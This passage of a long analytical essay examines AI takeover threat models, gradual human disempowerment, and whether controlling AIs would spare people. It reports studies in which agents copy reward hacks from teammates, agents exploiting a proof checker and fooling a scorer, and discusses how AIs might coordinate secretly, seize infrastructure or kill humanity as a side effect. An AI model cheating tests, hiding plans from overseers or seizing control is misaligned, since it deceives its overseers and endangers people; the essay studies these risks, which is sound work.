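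### Bad habits and joint plans

Karnofsky's population wins only if it acts together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the more modest possibility that cheating spreads from one AI agent to another. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Agents could be honest by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

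Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated anyway.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

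Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In one experiment with a different model, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

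This is good evidence that agents pick up bad habits from one another, but a joint plan requires much more than copying. Each of Vaid's agents copied a working method to pass its own test. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made almost no difference, as 53 of 84 agents copied it with the message and 54 without. No agent had to make a sacrifice for another or wait for the right moment. A takeover would require agents to share an aim that outlasted their separate tasks, divide up the work, wait until they were likely to succeed, and keep the plan secret until then.

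The agents that METR investigated after the Hugging Face incident did some of this, but their shared aim was to fool a scorer, and they would probably have had no reason to keep pursuing it after the test ended.

Copies of an AI that share a bad habit can do harm without planning to. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that individually safe agents often aren't safe as a group, and that misalignment developing during a task may appear in many copies at once. If millions of copies ran factories and networks, they could all go wrong in the same way on the same day, which could be a catastrophe but wouldn't leave anyone in charge.

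Secrecy may be the hardest part of a joint plan. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026 in which 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to every conjecture still open. But another group of agents, though copies of the same model, examined the fakes, warned the others, refused to take part and filed complaints. No human had told them about the cheating.

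If just one in a million copies reported a plot, a conspiracy of 300 million would produce about 300 reports. This calculation assumes that each copy decides independently, but copies of one model might all keep quiet for the same reason. Someone would also have to read the reports and act on them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people would stop it in time, because AIs could go from peace to fighting very quickly once they saw a chance to win together, as people do in revolutions and civil wars.

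A takeover wouldn't strictly require superintelligence, but without it AI systems would need large numbers, a common plan and a way to hide that plan. The evidence from 2026 supports only the first of these with any confidence. Anthropic acknowledged in August that very little is known about how agents behave together, so the lack of evidence for a common plan or a way to hide it isn't very reassuring.

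### How quick is "quickly"?

An AI could take control of computers very fast. If it found the right flaws, it could spread through badly defended networks in hours, and it could copy itself as fast as it could find chips to run the copies on.

An AI would take much longer to gain control of the physical world if it had to build its own robots and factories. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months, even with some of the world's richest companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Suppose machines had to do the physical work of a billion people before they could manage without human help, and they started with five million capable robots. They would need nearly eight doublings, which would take almost six years at nine months each, or less than eight months at one month each. The starting numbers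 are invented, but the example shows that the time needed depends mostly on how fast factories can produce more factories and robots.

Today's construction times aren't fixed, and a superintelligence might shorten that time a great deal by designing better machines and better ways to make them. But some steps would still have to happen in order, such as letting concrete set before building on it. A July 2026 report featured in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* found that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could delay an explosion in AI research, even with millions of automated researchers. Those limits are likely to be tighter in mining and construction.

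Alternatively, the AI could take over what people have already built. That could happen within months or even days, but only where AI systems already run the power grids, factories and weapons, much as the computers in the Life article did, or where the people running them keep following orders without knowing or caring who gives them.

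## Could control pass to machines without being seized?

The 1970 Life article already described such a handover. Darrach called people's dependence on computers "by now irreversible". He wrote that disconnecting the computers would immediately disrupt many American industries, the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the post, the food supply and the big government departments, and might cause them to break down completely.

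AI experts, whom Darrach doesn't name, expected dependence on machines to grow one office at a time. Economic planners would gradually hand over nearly all control of the national economy to machines because it had become too complex for them. The Department of Defense might have to let machines plan strategy because they would be cheaper and react faster. Diplomats would eventually defer to computers that predicted Russian policy by simulating the whole Soviet state.

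Minsky gave Darrach two reasons why people couldn't then switch the machines off. He said that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defences "is like cutting off its food supply". He also said that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and that with the American system off they "would have us at their mercy". Either dependence or rivalry would be enough on its own to keep the machines running.

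Everyone in this account gives up control for a sensible reason, and no machine has to want it.

### Why institutions look after people

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his colleagues gave the idea its modern name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). The term means that humans lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any seizure of power.

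Kulveit and colleagues begin with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Good laws and good intentions help, but institutions also need people. A company that depends on its staff has to pay them enough to live on, and a government funded by taxes has an interest in healthy, educated taxpayers. Culture has faced a similar limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely critical essay, accepts that societies could never drift far into ideas that stopped their members from being productive, because societies needed their work.

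Suppose AI can then do the work better and more cheaply. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty has higher costs than its competitors and loses customers to them. A ministry that insists on human decisions reacts more slowly than its foreign counterparts. Organizations that resist using AI are eventually replaced, and institutions can keep growing whether or not people do well. None of this requires a "deliberate scheme or powergrab" by AI, in Kulveit's words, quoted in Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026).

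The losses also reinforce one another. People without wages have less to spend on political campaigns and nothing to withhold in a strike, so governments listen to them less and have less reason to protect human jobs. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may persuade them that handing over still more control is natural. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the political result as an effective bureaucracy, governed by AI, with no working channels for democratic participation.

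### A government that stops needing its citizens

Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending supply 80% of a government's revenue, and taxes on companies supply the other 20%. (The figures are invented.) A general strike could cost the government up to 80% of its income while it lasted, so ministers have to bargain with the strikers. If AI did most of the work and the two shares were reversed, the same strike would cost up to 20%. But the government could lose up to 80% of its revenue if the AI companies moved their data centres abroad, so ministers would respond much more readily to those companies.

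Governments need soldiers as well as taxpayers. In February 1917 troops in Petrograd refused to keep firing at crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with armed drones wouldn't face that risk unless someone had built the drones to refuse. Jedlička writes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution.

Elections could continue throughout, and people without jobs could still vote, which is a good reason to think this argument may be too bleak. But if a defeated president refuses to leave, officials and soldiers have to enforce the result. Once machines do those jobs, enforcement depends on what whoever instructs the machines wants.

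The ministers might not stay in charge for long either. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain what the law is. A minister could still overrule the system but would rarely have time to check its reasoning.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper also says that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs and services, and are better examples of how a government can be generous to people without having to answer to them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969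 and has remained one. Its history supports the paper's advice to start taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care how the money is spent.

### Dogs, cats and fish

The legal scholar Brent Skorup thinks dependence is much more likely than extermination. In the Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, he argues that large differences in intelligence usually lead to submission or parasitism, as when people turned wolves into companions. He says an AI that sought to go on existing would realise that it needed people to pay its server bills, repair fibre-optic cables chewed through by squirrels and replace broken cooling fans. Trying to exterminate them would also provoke sabotage and generations of guerrilla war. Skorup therefore thinks the AI would do better to find human partners and reward them.

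The argument about maintenance, like Butler's version, no longer applies once machines can look after themselves, but Skorup's comparison with roads still does. More than 350,000 people died on American roads in the decade before he wrote, yet the country can't get rid of its motorways because too many people benefit from them. He expects AI to be just as hard to remove, partly because the harm will fall on a minority and the people best placed to object will have the least reason to. He predicts that most people will ride in robotaxis, while felons, dissidents and their families are put on lists that bar them from banks and flights.

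Matt Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, gives a gentler account in *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (2026), a lecture at Gresham College in London. He begins with his two dogs, which eat well, get good healthcare and do no work. Their wolf ancestors chose to come close to human campfires for warmth and scraps. Jones asks where the campfires of AI are and who is choosing to sit beside them.

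His animal comparisons distinguish several conditions that the word "pet" covers. In a dog's life, AI orders the groceries and spots illness before symptoms appear, and people gradually stop providing for themselves. A cat accepts the food but can leave through the cat flap. A reptile makes its own choices inside an enclosure designed by someone else. A caged bird keeps its intelligence but has little room to use it. A fish depends on its tank for everything and stays healthy only as long as nothing goes wrong.

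The cat and the fish differ mainly in how hard it would be for each to leave. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan dinner can stop tomorrow. An old person whose home has sensors that track movement, detect falls and call for help may find it harder to stop, because the family relies on the sensors too. Jones doesn't dismiss such systems, but he notes that they also define what counts as normal behaviour. He prefers a system his team designed with older people, which gives the data back to the occupants and lets them make sense of it.

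*We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (Stock, 2026) pushes the fish's position to its limit. In a thought experiment that Stock doesn't consider likely, people spend a century building AI into every factory, home and power station, and then the AI turns itself off. He guesses that 95% of people would be dead within months. This makes Minsky's remark about the food supply literal, except that the machine does the switching off. But the story only works if almost nobody keeps seeds, tools or working knowledge during that century. Farmers, hospitals and armies already keep reserves because ordinary power cuts alone make them worthwhile.

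The comparison with dogs explains how people could lose their independence without force, since each step towards dependence makes life more comfortable, but it is a much weaker account of how people themselves would change. Tamer wolves stayed near people and had their pups there, so inherited temperament changed over many generations, and later people bred dogs on purpose. Convenience by itself changes habits, not what children inherit, so the children of someone who can't read a map can still learn to read one. At 25 years a generation, even ten generations would take 250 years, and unless an owner deliberately bred people, there is no obvious reason why the tamest would have the most children.

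Jones's dogs also have an owner, who decides what they eat and when they go out. In Kulveit's scenario there may be no owner, only thousands of companies and government offices running AI for their own purposes. People could then be as dependent as pet fish without anyone keeping them.

### Could people take power back?

People often delegate decisions without losing control of them, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to recover it. People disempowered in this way might still be numerous and prosperous.

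*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that some people would keep their influence because they would own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the humans who own capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. The few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies would have strong reasons to keep power, and they are few enough to strike a deal. Truthful AI advisers could also warn them if they were losing power. The essay therefore expects power to end up with a small number of humans. It guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as all humans losing power while AI is technically under control.

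Defenders of the gradual argument reply that ownership protects people only as far as the state enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live entirely on dividends can't, so they depend completely on the courts and the tax office. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. HM Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in setting them.

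The royal example supports the argument less than it seems to, because English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed in 1649, and James II was deposed in 1688. Later monarchs gave way more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the kings who resisted.

The point about ownership is convincing when applied to the people at the top, but a citizen with no shares and no work to withhold would lose influence either way. The point still counts against Minsky's picture, because a few owners commanding obedient AI would be a human oligarchy rather than rule by machines.

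AI could also strengthen human institutions. If everyone had a truthful assistant that read every bill and understood the tax code, voters could watch their governments far more closely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* even suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake. Better oversight by voters would depend on companies selling truthful assistants and on people choosing them.

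The evidence on what people choose is a little discouraging. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They did not count the loss of a skill alone, since a sailor who navigates by GPS instead of the stars can still act on his own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

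But users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation. Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who leaves ratings could explain that. Using AI to write private messages is very different from using it to govern, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm. Still, a company that trains its assistants on user approval may end up favouring the ones that do people's thinking for them.

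Machines have been replacing human work for over two centuries, yet most people in industrial countries have gained votes, income and legal rights in that time. People also fight back. Jedlička cites the English textile workers known as Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. He objects that the gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat society as passive. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he thinks a global and permanent loss of power is unlikely.

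These examples show that people would resist, but not that they would win. Earlier machines took over only some tasks, so unions and reformers could bargain with the labour that was still needed. The studios came to terms with the writers because they couldn't yet make films without them. The Luddites had less leverage. Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence, the government sent soldiers to protect the machines, and the machines stayed. If AI did nearly all the work, strikers would have even less to withhold. The precedent is reassuring only while much important work still needs people, which could be a long time if institutions change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

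Jedlička also predicts that people whose livelihoods depend on AI would form a bloc to defend it against people who had lost out because of it. That fits Skorup's point about beneficiaries. A conflict between the two groups might stop the handover, or speed it up if the side with the machines won.

### Slower than a seizure

A handover like this would probably take decades, because organisations have to replace staff, rewrite rules and let old skills disappear. A rapid takeoff would shorten the process but not remove all of those delays. People would therefore have more time to respond than in a sudden seizure. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that they could study the problem as it unfolded and use AI to help correct it. But correction would get harder as dependence on machines grew, so people would have to act before it became too difficult.

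People would notice individual changes, such as layoffs and unstaffed government offices, but might not notice when the changes added up to something they couldn't undo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people had ceded their authority, and suggests tracking it with long-running studies. The general danger is public knowledge, and CBS News covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Landymore quotes Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace, as telling CBS that gradual disempowerment was "on the very top of my list". Chooi added that many people feel powerless because a solution would take so much effort from the whole of society. Unlike people living under a hidden ruler, the people he describes know what is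 happening but can't stop it.

Control could pass to machines without any AI intending it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. In the pathway it describes, AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to live. Obedient systems could cause this if each served its own company or ministry rather than people in general. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the scenario more plausible with some mild misalignment, such as assistants that play down long-term risks because their users prefer not to hear about them. This is a much smaller failing than the ambition an AI would need to seize control.

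A slow handover could also make a sudden seizure easier, because AIs would already be running the power grid, weapons and budget. To remain able to switch the machines off, a country would have to keep paying people to practise work that the machines did better, and its rivals might decide not to.

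## Would machines in control leave any humans alive?

In the Life article, people survive only as long as the machines allow it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't expect that to be long. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They explain in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an essay on the book's website, that the title is not a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

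### Killed as a side effect

The AI in their argument is indifferent to people, not hostile. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He had explained his reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to living things and can do more of what it wants with more resources.

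Such an AI could burn plants and animals for energy. The Sun offers far more, but the AI could take both, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a structure called a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Living people are also a threat to the AI. They may be no match for a superintelligence, but they built one and could build another that might be. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them than to police them forever.

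Soares says cows still exist partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

Some of these reasons are much weaker than others. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it over ten days. If he is right, a machine that could run for billions of years would gain very little by burning the whole living world. Policing humans might also take few resources. A commenter on Soares's post points out that several superintelligent guards per person would need little compared with what it takes to keep the person alive.

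Industrial growth is a more plausible way for machines to kill everyone. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, about one six-thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Machines running on nuclear fusion could use 600 times as much, which would add a tenth to the heat the planet must radiate and warm it by about 7°C, ignoring feedbacks such as melting ice. If their energy use doubled every year, growing from today's level to that one would take a little over nine years. Three more doublings would warm the planet by more than 40°C in total. An AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to stop expanding before then.

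### What would it cost to spare people?

Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power and no concern for humans would kill everyone. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he argues that sparing people would take so few resources that AIs might do it if they cared even slightly.

Keeping people alive would mainly delay the machines' expansion into space, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A delay would lose them some resources because distant galaxies become unreachable as the universe expands, but that happens over billions of years. Greenblatt estimates that the machines would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually have.

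*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that expects humanity to survive without power, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so even a billionth of them would be four galaxies. Whether an AI would consider that a trivial amount to give up depends entirely on what it wants.

An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the world they live in. It could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Or it could scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources.

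In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky objects that an AI would not leave the Earth some sunlight merely because it would lose little by doing so. He calculates that a gap in a Dyson sphere just large enough to light the Earth would lose the AI 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. That is the same share as $77 out of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. He would run out of money after giving $77 to about 2.2 billion causes, and there are many more possible causes than that.

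This is a good answer to people who think that the size of the solar system alone will protect us. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, who also thinks the AI would need a motive to spare us. But because sparing us would take few of its resources, a weak motive might be enough.

### Adding up the deaths

Greenblatt uses this reasoning to make numerical estimates. All of them apply only if a takeover has already happened, and they exclude power that people hand over in deals the AIs largely keep.

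He first considers whether people would survive the AIs' industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Such a motive might fail if the AIs were so impatient that a month's delay mattered, or if they were racing one another and could not agree to slow down. They might also never act on it, much as human organisations rarely attend to tiny priorities, even those that take little effort. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion.

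He then makes some allowance for stronger motives. He sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care a lot, which he defines as more than one part in a thousand, and they may not want rapid industrial growth at all. With these allowances, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself could also kill many people. Killing people might make it easier to win or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more. If there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from something like a pandemic.

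Finally, an AI might actively want people dead. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, but people feature so heavily in an AI's training that the AI could end up with strange preferences about them.

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people, in expectation |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people, in expectation |
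| An active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people, in expectation |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, or slightly less after allowing for overlap, and Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected toll to about half of humanity. This is an average over very different outcomes, from almost nobody dying to everybody dying.

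These are one researcher's guesses, and Greenblatt describes them as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. They also depend on how he defines death and extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI rewrites their minds without their consent so thoroughly that they become someone else, but not if they willingly become software. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die, in this sense, within 300 years.

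The result depends most on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little about people. A commenter who shares much of Greenblatt's reasoning puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that people are safe from industrial expansion from about 70% to 12%, and most takeovers would then kill most people. Estimates like these can also change without new evidence. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%.

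### Would an AI be slightly kind?

Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback, argued with Soares about this in 2023. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, and he objected to treating their deaths as nearly certain.

Christiano's main evidence that AI might spare some humans is how humans themselves behave. A trillionth of the world's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on avoiding offence to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. People also care a little about weak creatures that can do nothing for them in return. Christiano sees no good reason to think that only evolved animals would care in this way. Developers train AI to imitate people and reward it for seeming kind, and minds with many jumbled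 preferences are more likely to include some concern for others.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that knowing about kindness would make an AI kind. *If AIs are trained on human data*, another essay on their book's website, accepts that training on human writing makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but denies that the AI will then pursue what people mean by their favourite words.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that slight kindness might not give people anything they want. An AI could have some human values and lack others, rather than holding all of them weakly, and each preference would interact with the others. People who love nature might edit out the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the power, and an AI that was fond of humans might edit humans too.

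An AI that cares slightly about free people getting what they want might grant any wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count every animal equally as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the microscopic worms that outnumber all other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples, none of which they predict, to show that an AI could care in many different ways and that few of them would lead to a wonderful future.

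In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans in the AI's position, trying to do what ants would want according to the ants' own concepts. In one version, a disease spreads that the humans could have contained if they had spent some time learning about the world. So even a sincere helper can fail a less intelligent species if it sticks to what that species can understand.

Christiano replied that if people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the method, most people would try another one. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what is good for the creatures to work out that the creatures didn't want to die. Soares answered that people have inconsistent preferences and might welcome each step towards something they would have rejected at the start. But he also said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random values would keep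 existing humans and warp them, instead of killing them.

That concession matters here because surviving is a much lower standard than flourishing. People ruled forever by the morals of the 2020s would still be alive, as would most people in the other examples. So the examples are better evidence that survivors would be unhappy than that nobody would survive. The exceptions are an AI that edits people beyond recognition and one that replaces them with something it likes better. Soares says he doesn't count an optimised copy of humanity as survival.

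A commenter on Soares's post suggests a simpler motive, respect for the boundaries of creatures that already exist. An AI with this motive wouldn't want to create humans, but it would avoid interfering with those already alive. This is an easier target than benevolence because the AI wouldn't need to understand human happiness.

Even real kindness might not last. One contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* expects the kind of selection Hendrycks described to favour the AIs that are best at seizing resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that capable, well-coordinated AIs could stop their own values from drifting, so a little kindness could persist indefinitely. That seems plausible for a single AI in firm control, but much less so for thousands of competing AIs.

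Christiano is more convincing than those who think extinction is nearly certain, because nobody knows enough about the minds of future AIs to rule out that they would care slightly about humans. But his main evidence comes from humans alone, a species that has driven many others extinct, and that evidence can't by itself support a figure as high as 85%.

### Bees, Oreos and aliens

An AI with no kindness might still find people useful, even after machines had taken over the maintenance work that Skorup and Butler had in mind.

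Supporters of a longer partnership often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic law that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, one needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If each specialises in what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45 hours.

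However, the law rests on the assumption that both countries go on existing. The stronger country may still gain more by taking its neighbour's land than by trading with it. Yudkowsky compares planning to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to planning to get $77 out of Arnault by selling him an Oreo, when he can buy one for less elsewhere.

A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI can do everything people do for less than it costs to keep them alive, it makes more sense to get rid of the people and spend the savings on more AI. AI may not be far from that point. On Karnofsky's assumptions, the chips of January 2026 would have needed about 70 watts to run each copy of a human-level AI. A human body uses about 100 watts, not counting the farmland and sunlight needed to produce its food.

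Machines might keep people alive because people could add something machines lack, such as a different point of view. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design other minds that would be more varied than people and take fewer resources to run. They also note that a human and a chess program working together now play worse than the program alone.

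Biology seems to offer more hope, because species with conflicting aims often cooperate or keep out of each other's way. People could exterminate bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. A superintelligence should be much better than people at spotting such chances to cooperate, and it could discuss them with us, which people can't do with bees. Greater ability also makes it easier to avoid a rival, not only to kill one, so power alone needn't make extermination more likely.

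This argument from mutualism is right that conflicting aims don't always end in slaughter. But bees are safe only while people have no better way to pollinate crops. The relationships we see today are also a biased sample, because they leave out species that didn't survive contact with people, such as the moas, giant flightless birds of New Zealand that died out within about two centuries of people's arrival. Most of the creatures that people ignore, such as plankton, live where people don't want to build. If the machines' industry heated the whole planet, humans would have no such refuge, and the machines could kill everyone without deciding to.

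Curiosity might also lead machines to keep humans alive. *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep humanity, because destroying us would destroy information. It adds that statistical summaries would be a poor substitute, because rare events and unusual individuals often matter in complex systems. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption that a superintelligence would be curious in this way. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that even an AI that valued interesting things could make something more interesting than humans out of the same matter.

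A curious AI would also need only a limited number of people. A sample of three million has a 95% chance of including at least one person with a trait found in one in a million. Curiosity might therefore lead an AI to keep a few million people alive, but it gives little reason to keep eight billion.

An AI might also keep humans as insurance, because they could turn out to be useful in some way it hasn't foreseen and would be hard to recreate. James Miller and three co-authors wrote *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023) to give a future AI self-interested reasons to preserve humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) updated their letter in *Epistle to the Successor*, hoping it would end up in an AI's training data. But the insurance argument has the same weakness as the last one, since a cautious AI could keep just a few thousand people. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes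 an AI that keeps even less, storing only genetic data and an archive of the internet and restarting humanity when convenient.

One strange motive for sparing humans is trade with other powers. The AI might meet aliens who care about humans, or who judge strangers by how they treat the weak. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken control, and reward those that treated their makers well. Soares thinks the arguments for cooperating with powers one never meets are confused.

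Aliens might also be satisfied with copies of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the most plausible survival story they know is one in which the AI kills everyone but keeps records and sells them to aliens, who run digital humans in a zoo. Whether this would count as survival is debatable. An AI with perfect records has no need to keep the original humans alive for billions of years, so the prospect of trade with aliens is a weak reason to expect anyone alive today to survive.

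### Is a stronger AI less deadly?

A slight motive to spare people might save them from an AI that had already taken control, but not from one that was still fighting for it. Suppose a fairly weak AI has a 60% chance of taking over if it spares people and a 90% chance if it kills most of them. It will spare them only if their survival is worth at least half as much to it as everything else it would gain by taking over, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Suppose instead that a much stronger AI is certain to win if it kills people and has a 99.9999% chance if it doesn't. It will spare them even if their survival is worth only about a millionth as much to it as everything else.

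Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AIs to kill more people for this sort of reason. A weak AI might need to carry out threats to make governments back down, and it might have no other way to be sure that people could not fight back. A very powerful AI could protect itself using almost none of its resources. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources.

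An AI's lead over other AIs also affects whether people survive. An AI that controls everything would lose almost nothing from Greenblatt's one-month delay, but an AI at war with an equal could lose everything in that time. Christiano thinks that if people die after a takeover, the most likely cause is rival AIs stripping the Earth to avoid falling behind one another. A balance of power among AIs might therefore prevent a takeover, but it could also make one much deadlier if it happened anyway.

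If a takeover happens, a fast takeoff with one clear winner is probably easier for humans to survive than a long struggle. That is no reason to want a fast takeoff, because it also makes a takeover more likely to succeed and gives people less time to prevent one. A strong AI would also need human workers less.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), doubts that there is much middle ground between an AI killing few or no people and killing everyone. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Once armies, hospitals and power grids failed, deaths could rise suddenly.

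Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. The figure comes from a wider forecast that includes futures with no takeover. That forecast gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. Levin doesn't show the calculation, but if half of humanity dies in the middle cases and every takeover kills more than 1% of people, the result is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. If Levin made those assumptions, the estimate excludes the possibility of a takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people.

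The resistance Levin describes would be most dangerous to an AI that had to fight its way to power. An AI that could disable every weapon at once might provoke just as much anger but would have much less reason to kill the people who felt it.

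## Would the survivors be pets, and would that be bad if the owner were kind?

If machines took control and spared some people, the survivors wouldn't necessarily be pets. A family dog, a dairy cow, a panda in a zoo and an elephant in a national park are all alive because humans allow it, but they lead very different lives. The differences depend mostly on who benefits from the arrangement and how much of the animal's life people control.

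### Forms of keeping

The table applies those two tests to people living under an AI and lists the motives that seem most likely to lead to each arrangement.

| Form | Who benefits | What the AI controls | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | The owner, and often the pet | Food, movement, breeding, numbers | Affection, enjoyment of company |
| Zoo animal | Visitors and researchers | Food, movement, breeding, numbers | Curiosity |
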